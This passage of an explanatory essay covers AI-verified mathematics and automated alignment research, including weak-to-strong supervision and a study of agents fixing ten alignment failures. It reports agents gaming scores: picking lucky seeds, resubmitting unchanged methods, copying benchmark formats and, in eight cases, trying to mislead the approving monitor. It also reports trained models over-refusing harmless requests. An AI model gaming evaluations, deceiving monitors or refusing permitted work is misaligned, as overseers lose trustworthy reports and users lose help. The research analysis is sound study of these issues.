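The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 needed more attention. The most serious was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49), according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom's team worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to fill the gap with a new theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook,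 2026) notes that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

That claim had remained for forty years in one of the most important proofs in the subject. Human review of very long proofs evidently has a false acceptance rate well above zero, and AI has made a far stricter check practical.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement means what they think it means.

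Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People discover a mistake of this kind when they try to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. If the author had required positive numbers but also accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4, the statement would be true, and Lean would accept a proof based on Fermat's seventeenth-century argument.

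Anthropic could largely rule this out, because Mathlib already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and comparator confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched it. The classification was harder to check because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. In November, Buzzard wrote in a Xena post that no human he had met claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

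This is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a real simple group, because if they did, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. It is weaker evidence that they don't let in groups that don't belong, since looser definitions would make the theorem easier to prove. Still, while nobody could read the proof, the 5,600 lines are less than 1/7,000 of the full project, and a few specialists could read them in a reasonable time.

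Sometimes the formal theorem is openly different from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

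### The Yang–Mills review

Experts had to settle this question for a major new result in autumn 2026. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced an AI proof on 26 October, with a version in Lean, and gave the material to a committee of five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross.

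The experts spent their time on the statement. On 3 November they were still checking that the definitions agreed with standard physics and mathematics, and they planned to release the Lean proof as soon as they finished (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Mathematicians pressed them to publish sooner (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The Lean proof appeared on 10 November without the 1,147-page written version (Lausson, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

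In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

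The human part of the check therefore took about two weeks up to the release of the Lean proof, and a month up to the statement of 25 November. That is quick for a result of this importance, but far longer than the Lean kernel needs. It also took up the time of five people whose work few others could have done. The committee released OpenAI's remaining material on the same day, marked as unassessed. If AI companies produce many such results, the backlog of proofs waiting for experts will grow much faster than the backlog waiting for Lean.

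The committee's tests suggest a way to shorten that queue. An expert who doubts a definition can often test it by writing another formal statement, such as a property that the right object must have, then having an AI prove it and Lean check the proof. Someone still has to think of the right tests. But once experts have vetted a definition and added it to a library like Mathlib, later projects can use it with almost no extra work.

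### Credit and importance

The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean can't check this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

A similar dispute followed OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that Buckmaster, an outside mathematician, had asked whether OpenAI pursued directions derived from unpublished research by him and others, and that OpenAI denied it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company later credited Buckmaster and a colleague for concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognize their priority. Anyone can check the mathematics by running the Lean proof, but judging the dispute requires knowing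 who saw which work and when they saw it.

Mathematicians may also learn very little from a correct proof. Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and told reporters that Claude's version reveals nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. Even a new proof can be hard to learn from. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, asks what one of OpenAI's proofs implies about quantum information and answers, "I have no idea." This isn't always the case. The classification project repaired a real gap and produced a new theorem on the way, although people had to recognize that the theorem was worth having.

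### Proofs about AI models

Alignment researchers would like the same certainty about how AI systems behave. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to get it for very small models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then looked for proofs that a given model is right at least a certain share of the time.

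The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input, which gives an exact result. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 16.8 million inputs, which is manageable, but with eight numbers there are 281 trillion. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works, for instance that one part finds the largest number and another copies it to the output. This lets the proof cover huge numbers of inputs at once.

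The researchers built 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, although a more faithful account of the model's workings gave a stronger one. The main obstacle was that real networks never match a simple explanation exactly, because each part has small irregularities. A short proof must assume these combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice, so the guaranteed accuracy can fall far below the true accuracy.

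In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned to combine elements of a group. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These networks are still tiny, and a large language model would require a much larger saving because nobody could list all of its possible inputs.

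Another difficulty, besides size, is that "be honest" has no exact definition, unlike "pick the largest number". Suppose the honesty team somehow proved that its model makes false statements in fewer than 1% of conversations. The theorem would need a formal definition of a false statement and a precise description of the conversations it covers. It would not cover a user who asks for something outside that description, or a model that misleads people by leaving things out. It would also apply only to the exact model described, so the guarantee would no longer hold after further fine-tuning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks formal methods make alignment work easier to evaluate, and he is right about the reasoning from assumptions to conclusion. But the team would still need its earlier, slower and noisier checks to find out whether the assumptions hold for real users.

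## Weak-to-strong supervision: success on small models, no clear gain at production scale

Most alignment research has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have to build a test that a computer can score and hope the score reflects what they care about. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had come close to the maximum score on one such test within five days. When the company tried one of the agents' methods on a commercial model, it found no clear improvement.

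### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. This gets harder as models improve, because a person can't reliably judge a million lines of code written by a more capable system. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the person. The small model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a much stronger model on those labels. The strong model may copy the mistakes. But if it can already do the task, imperfect labels may be enough to show it which task to do, and it can end up better than the small model.

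The score is called *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, and it requires three measurements on the same test:

1. The weak model's accuracy after training on correct labels.
2. The strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels.
3. The strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, which serves as a ceiling.

PGR is then

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model).

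Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25. A student that reaches 79% has a PGR of 0.95, and one that does worse than the weak model has a negative PGR. Each percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, so a small random change in accuracy looks large in PGR.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a GPT-2-level model to teach GPT-4. Simply training GPT-4 on the weaker model's labels typically recovered about half the performance gap on standard language tasks, but usually only about a tenth on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Predicting these preferences is close to what companies need when they train a chatbot, and Anthropic's agents worked on a version of this task.

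### Nine agents and a two-hour experiment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a team of nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They proposed methods, trained models and analysed the results without a prescribed workflow. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between them was large, the teacher did better than chance, and a fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

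The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote scoring service, which returned the PGR on questions held back from training. Some of these questions came from different datasets. The agents could submit as many times as they liked.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They ran for a total of 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

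The researchers tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The researchers also spent less time, about 112 hours if they worked eight-hour days, compared with the agents' 800. The agents far outperformed well-tuned versions of existing methods, but the result doesn't show how well people would have done with the same time and freedom. The $18,000 leaves out the researchers' work on the test, which Wen and colleagues describe as substantial.

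Short runs made the search possible. An agent that spent all its time training one model after another could finish at least twelve a day, so 800 agent-hours were enough for at least 400 runs. If each run had taken two days, they would have been enough for about 17.

Parallel agents also need to try different things. When Wen and colleagues gave all nine the same open brief, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), their score was still almost three times the human score, but well below 0.97. Giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, kept the search broad.

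A second study suggests that the agents owed much of their success to having a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and no score to improve. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the two papers used in the study firmly rejected what the agents wrote. Both runs gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Still, these newer agents did much worse than the earlier ones, which could check their progress with a scoring service.

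### Lucky seeds

A method's score depends partly on the random seed used in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that rerunning identical training with new seeds moved the results about twice as much as the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks. On the most variable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (variance 18.22). No seed was consistently best across tasks.

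An agent with unlimited scoring can turn this variation into a higher score. In the most extreme case that Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.

As a rough estimate, suppose a change of seed typically moves accuracy by two points, or 0.1 of PGR in the earlier example. The best of 50 seeds will on average lie 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so its PGR will be about 0.22 higher than the method's average. The winner's curse alone would add almost as much as the human researchers' whole score. Some of the gain may be real for the winning model, since some seeds do produce better models. But the agents were supposed to find better methods, and anyone who reruns the method with a new seed should expect the average result.

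Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed this kind of behaviour only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and behaved in the same way, partly because much of the gain from lucky seeds comes from the first few draws. In the example, the best of 1,000 seeds gains 0.32, the best of 100 gains 0.25, and the best of ten still gains 0.15. A cap of ten also leaves nine agents with about one submission each, which is too few for honest work.

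Repeated selection, where each new candidate builds on earlier scores, can do more damage. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) explains that for candidates fixed in advance, the largest error among *k* scores on the same test grows at most with the square root of log *k*. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow with the square root of *k* itself when participants exploit the feedback. Going from ten submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first limit by about 1.7 and the second by ten. A moderate cap on submissions could therefore reduce score inflation even if the agents keep picking seeds. Wen and colleagues report that the behaviour continued but not how much it added to the scores.

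Blum and Hardt propose revealing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Participants then learn nothing from small fluctuations, and the worst-case error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but small, genuine improvements also go unreported. The scoring service could instead retrain each method with several fresh seeds and return the average, though each check would then take several times as much compute. One of the agents' own methods, with a PGR of 0.93, legitimately used the same principle by training with 16 seeds and combining the predictions.

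The agents also found several ways to raise the score by exploiting patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring. The researchers had not predicted any of these exploits.

### New data

Wen and colleagues compare the test to a validation set, the data that researchers use for tuning, because the agents had received so many scores from it. A fair test of the methods needed data that had played no part in the search, so the researchers tried two of the leading methods on two new tasks, judging the correctness of programs and of answers to mathematics problems. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

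| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below zero |

The best method's score of 0.94 on mathematics problems is good evidence that it was a real advance for these models, because luck with the chat questions can't carry over to mathematics. Its coding score was much lower, but still about twice the best human-tuned result.

The second method relied heavily on guesses the strong model could make without training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. Such reversals also occur in image recognition. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studied cases where the student's training images differed from those the teacher had learned from. With 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student ended up worse than its weak teacher.

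### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic next tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, using its production training system and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chatbot replies are.

The method it tried, which Wen and colleagues call EM posterior, corrects the weak teacher's labels before training the student on them. First, the untrained strong model predicts which of two replies is better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. The method also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. It then combines the strong model's predictions with the teacher's labels using Bayes' rule, trains the student on the result, and repeats the correction twice with the student's improved predictions.

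Suppose the teacher prefers reply B and is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. If the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61,

and the label changes to A. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the combined probability is 0.42 and the teacher's label stands. The method can correct mistakes only when the strong model has a fairly definite opinion.

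On Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues say this is because the base model's preferences between replies in the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They prompted it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and didn't try having it reason first.

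Anthropic's two accounts appear to differ on which method was tested in production. The shorter account describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the record of 0.97. If the technical account is right, Anthropic has not reported a production test of the agents' best method.

One attempt can show that a good score on the small models doesn't guarantee a large gain in production. It is also evidence against a large gain from this method as the team set it up. A small gain remains possible, and detecting one would take more runs or a larger evaluation.

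But one attempt is weak evidence about the agents' methods in general. Even if nine in ten of the methods worked on Sonnet 4, a trial of one would still fail one time in ten. The attempt also doesn't show why the method failed, because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. Anthropic suggests that the failure may be due to the limits of an early trial that used a simple scoring method and tested a single idea.

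The earlier OpenAI work gives a stronger reason to expect that results won't carry over when model size changes. Burns and colleagues tested a technique that reinforces the student's confident answers when they conflict with the teacher's labels. With small students it did slightly worse than plain training, so researchers who had only small students would probably have rejected it. With the largest student and the smallest teacher, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

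Wen and colleagues may have lost good ideas in the same way. They report that methods based on reinforcement learning, or on giving the model examples in its prompt, mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. Testing the best methods on Sonnet 4 can reveal which ones work only on small models, but it can't recover a method that the agents abandoned because it failed on the small models.

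### Why coverage was the limit

Coverage limited how much the agents could help. The researchers kept cost and latency low by choosing small models, and as a result the score covered too little of the production setting. Noise also inflated some scores, but averaging over more seeds would only have measured performance on the Qwen models more accurately. Spending another $18,000 on the same search would not have improved coverage either.

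The method may be sound if Wen and colleagues are right that they asked Sonnet 4 for its opinions too crudely. Coverage would still have been the limit, because the score on the small models did not show that the method would need a different way of asking Sonnet 4 for its opinions.

A team could regain some coverage while keeping experiments fast. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work on several datasets and domains during the search, so that a trick that works on only one of them is rewarded less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this approach in their later study of ten alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and found methods that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

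Researchers can hold back models as well as data. Burns and colleagues held back GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks until they had developed their methods, so their final test changed both the task and the scale. Anthropic could have held back a larger pair of Qwen models in the same way. If the method had failed on that pair with the same chat data, model size would have been the likely cause. If it had worked, the production data or the way the team questioned Sonnet 4 would have become a more likely explanation for the production result.

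The company could also have used the small-model scores to choose a shortlist of methods to test on Sonnet 4, instead of a single method, as in the earlier example of a proxy followed by a perfect check. This would have shown whether EM posterior was an unlucky choice, but each extra method would have needed production computing and engineers' time to adapt it.

Success on Sonnet 4 would still have left a larger question of coverage, which is whether the method works with human supervisors, because the weak model only stands in for one. Burns and colleagues give two reasons this comparison may be too easy. First, a future model will probably know a lot about how people behave, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than today's strong models copy a small model's. Second, today's models have read a lot of human text at the skill level the tests require, but a superhuman model will have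 no examples of superhuman work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research has to rely on proxies of this kind, and that judging how far their results carry over is among the hardest parts of the work. Weak-to-strong supervision can't be checked directly on the tasks it is meant for, because PGR requires correct labels and people can no longer supply them for those tasks.

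## Fixing ten alignment failures with a thirty-minute training run

The disappointing result on Sonnet 4 left open whether agents with a broader score would have found methods that carry over to new settings. In Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures, published in August 2026, agents had to improve several scores at once, and their methods also worked on tests they had never seen. When the researchers gave the agents a single benchmark instead, most of this success disappeared.

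### Five agents and a shared leaderboard

Seven of the ten failures are deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, concealing uncertainty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). The other three are *jailbreaks*, in which a user disguises a harmful request and the model complies; *prompt injections*, in which the model follows an instruction that someone hid in a document or tool output; and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

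For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked an open model of roughly two to seven billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper that explains the method, before any results exist.
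3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark questions or text written by a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer relative of the H100.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result to a shared leaderboard.

The ban on text from stronger models matters because the agents could otherwise have taught the small models to imitate Claude. A typical run produced about 150 methods, or one per 1.6 agent-hours if all five agents worked for the full 48 hours. At the reported $4 per agent-hour, the agents' model use for such a run would cost $960, excluding the GPUs.

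Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks, averaging about 200 test examples each. For each benchmark, the program calculated the headroom closed, which is the method's improvement over the untrained model's score divided by the gap between that score and a perfect one. It then combined these shares with a *geometric mean*, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*-th root.

A geometric mean penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 60% of the headroom on each of three benchmarks scores 60%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 5% scores 34%, although its ordinary average is 62%. If any benchmark stays at or below its starting level, the score is zero. An agent gains little by perfecting a trick that works on only one benchmark.

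### Results on unseen tests

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the headroom. They closed 82% for deception, 79% for prompt injection and 40% for hallucination.

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Some of these tests were much harder to pass than others. The prompt injection test moved to a new setting in which the model uses software tools, while the power seeking test used different games from the same benchmark, so success on it is weaker evidence that the method works widely.

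For each failure, the researchers then applied one leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the held-out benchmark persisted. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

The last test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for several turns, and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The methods improved the ratings for almost every failure and conversation length. This is the cleanest evidence in the main study because the researchers didn't use the audit results to select anything, whereas they had used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to test further.

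### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. The team implemented every idea and trained the model with three random seeds. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

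But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. They also warn of the winner's curse, since the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Even without noise, the agents would benefit from having more attempts. If human and AI ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would on average lie about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six only 1.27.

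Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents scored 85% on deception, averaged over the best methods from several runs, and the human researchers 20%, averaged over all six of their ideas. Anthropic itself says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The scoring rule probably hurt the researchers too. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. An idea can't score above zero if even one benchmark fails to improve, but an agent can see which benchmark that was and try again.

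On deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea shared a core mechanism. Both trained the model on its own answers so that it would answer a question under pressure the same way it answers the plain question. The team also compared 30 new runs started from human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. These results suggest that the agents' lead came more from repeated access to the checker than from better initial ideas.

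Repeated access didn't help much when the agents were limited to methods that worked poorly. In one sycophancy run, the researchers allowed only plain fine-tuning on example answers, though the agents could construct any training data they liked. The agents proposed more methods in that run than in any other in the comparison, but the best one closed 4.5% of the headroom. Allowing one more technique, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no such restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between 4.5% and 26.4% is large.

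### One benchmark instead of several

The agents' success could have come from their skill or from being scored on a range of benchmarks. To find out which, Chen and colleagues scored a prompt-injection team on only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, and then tested the team's winner on the others.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (scored) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction (unseen) | −11.9% |
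| Tensor Trust, hijacking (unseen) | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent (unseen) | 69.4% |

In their text, Chen and colleagues discuss only the first three rows and conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark. The fourth row, taken from their chart of the same experiment, shows that the method worked almost as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark the agents had optimised for, so that conclusion is too strong.

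The InjecAgent result also shows that a single held-out benchmark has limited coverage. InjecAgent was the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection. A team that optimised one benchmark and then checked the winner on InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalised well, and missed that it left the model slightly more vulnerable to another kind of attack.

The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, one team each for the HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks. Together the teams proposed 1,188 methods, of which 453 went through training and scoring. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

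Almost none of this carried over when the team tested each winner on three other measures: the two remaining jailbreak benchmarks and the share of harmless requests that the model still answered. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three winners, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each case one measure rose and the other two fell, so some real changes cancelled out in the average, but none of the winners was a general fix.

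Many methods raised the score by making the model refuse more often. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a separate test for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. On HarmBench the figures were 80.1% and 28.6%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

These experiments come closer than any others in this study to varying coverage alone, because the agents, the target model and the training budget stayed much the same while the score became narrower. However, the jailbreak teams had eight agents instead of five, and scoring fewer benchmarks meant using fewer questions, which adds noise. Noise can't explain why these methods made large gains on the scored benchmark and little or none on most of the others. A noisier score would have made the gains smaller or less certain on every benchmark.

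Scoring several benchmarks costs more than scoring one, and someone has to prepare them. For each candidate benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test elicited the intended behaviour. They also required each benchmark to differ from the others in subject, source, scoring or format. This work provided much of the coverage that the agents could then use at $4 an hour.

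### Little gain above the middle of the leaderboard

Even the combined score may stop being informative near the top of the leaderboard. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different positions on it, with 100 conversations for each method.

| Method | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
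| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower scores are safer. On prompt injection, the method near the middle improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception it did slightly better than the winner, though the difference is well within the noise. The benchmarks were useful for identifying poor methods but may have been little help in choosing among good ones.

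Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may have stopped providing useful information, the small models may have been nearly as safe as they could get, or audit scores may still be improving but too slowly to detect with so few methods. With only eight audited methods, we can't tell these explanations apart.

A related experiment supports the first explanation, at least for some failures. The researchers ran new searches on sycophancy and power seeking in which an AI judge blocked unsurprising ideas. On sycophancy, the novel winner closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the ordinary one, but did worse in the audit. On power seeking, both closed 41%, but the novel method was far safer in the audit. If the small models had reached their limit on power seeking, a method with the same benchmark score couldn't have been so much safer. These are single runs, so some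 of the difference may be luck.

A team could respond by stopping the search earlier and auditing more of the leading methods. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, so auditing the best ten methods then might be a better use of the remaining time than raising the score further.

### A capability test that missed ten-point drops

A safety method is of little use if it makes the model much less capable, so Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the untrained model's.

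This rule could detect only large drops. If a model answers a share *p* of all possible questions correctly, its score on *n* random questions has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At a score of 0.7 with 200 questions, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or 6.4 points, in each direction. Two scores must differ by about 12.7 points for their intervals not to overlap, or by 10.4 points with 300 questions. Chen and colleagues give the threshold as roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the test can only rule out a collapse.

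Detecting a drop of 3 points with the same rule would require a standard error of 0.77 points, which takes about 3,600 questions per benchmark. Even then, the rule would miss a true drop of exactly 3 points half the time because of random variation. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 6,100 questions.

All ten of the reported methods passed, even though instruction-following fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases, and mathematics fell by 10.0 points for the reward-hacking method. If training had no real effect on instruction-following, and each score were as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. The true odds are less extreme because several of the alignment failures shared a target model, and therefore a starting score. But the pattern across the ten methods is still much stronger evidence of harm than any single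 test.

Selection may have made the damage worse. The agents were looking for the method with the highest safety score that passed the capability test, so they had no reason to avoid a ten-point loss that would still pass. A method that did slightly too much damage could also pass by luck and be selected.

A better analysis would have detected smaller drops with the same questions. The confidence intervals for two scores can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends comparing two models question by question. If both tend to fail the same questions, much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. The table assumes a score of 0.7 and, in the last row, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results.

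| Rule for detecting a drop | Smallest drop detected with 200 questions | Questions needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Two intervals don't overlap | 12.7 points | 3,600 |
| Interval for the difference | 9.0 points | 1,800 |
| Interval for the paired difference | 6.4 points | 900 |

The untrained and trained models had answered the same questions, so the paired test would have needed no extra data. Under these assumptions, it would have rejected at least six of the ten reported methods. It would also reject more harmless methods by chance, about 2.5% on each benchmark, compared with 0.3% under the original unpaired rule. That seems worthwhile when agents can produce another candidate in an hour or two. With the stricter test, the agents might have found methods with fewer side effects, though probably with lower safety scores.

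Miller also considers what a team can do when it can't add more questions to a benchmark. In a worked example with 198 questions, two models have to differ by 13.2 points for a test to detect the difference 80% of the time. Sampling ten answers to each question lowers this to 7.5 points. Further samples help less and less, because they average out the variation in the answers but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

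The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When many of them concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. When questions were generated from one template, Chen and colleagues sensibly counted the underlying scenarios rather than the questions, but they accepted benchmarks with as few as 25 independent items.

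At that size the usual error bars become unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests where the model's true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. It recommends alternatives, such as the Wilson interval, that take no more effort to calculate.

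### Failures too rare for a small test

The standard formula fails when a model makes no mistakes. If *p* is 0, the standard error is also 0, so a model that behaves well in 20 conversations appears certain to always behave well.

A run of trials without a failure limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a model fails at a rate *r*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance drops below 5% once *r* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 200 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives almost the same one-sided limit if every failure rate is assumed equally likely beforehand.

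To show that a model lies in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a team therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without a lie. Those conversations also have to resemble real use. A test full of trick questions may find failures sooner, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them.

Agents also have little to work with when failures are rare, because a benchmark often won't detect them. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand conversations, a 200-question benchmark will show no failures 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9, so their results concern failures that were already common and easy to measure. For new or rare failures, they suggest training a model to predict them from what went wrong in earlier models. They also suggest building tests automatically from a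 few recorded examples, which would help with failures that someone has already noticed.

### Reruns for a lucky score

Chen and colleagues searched the records of 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some cases fell into more than one category.

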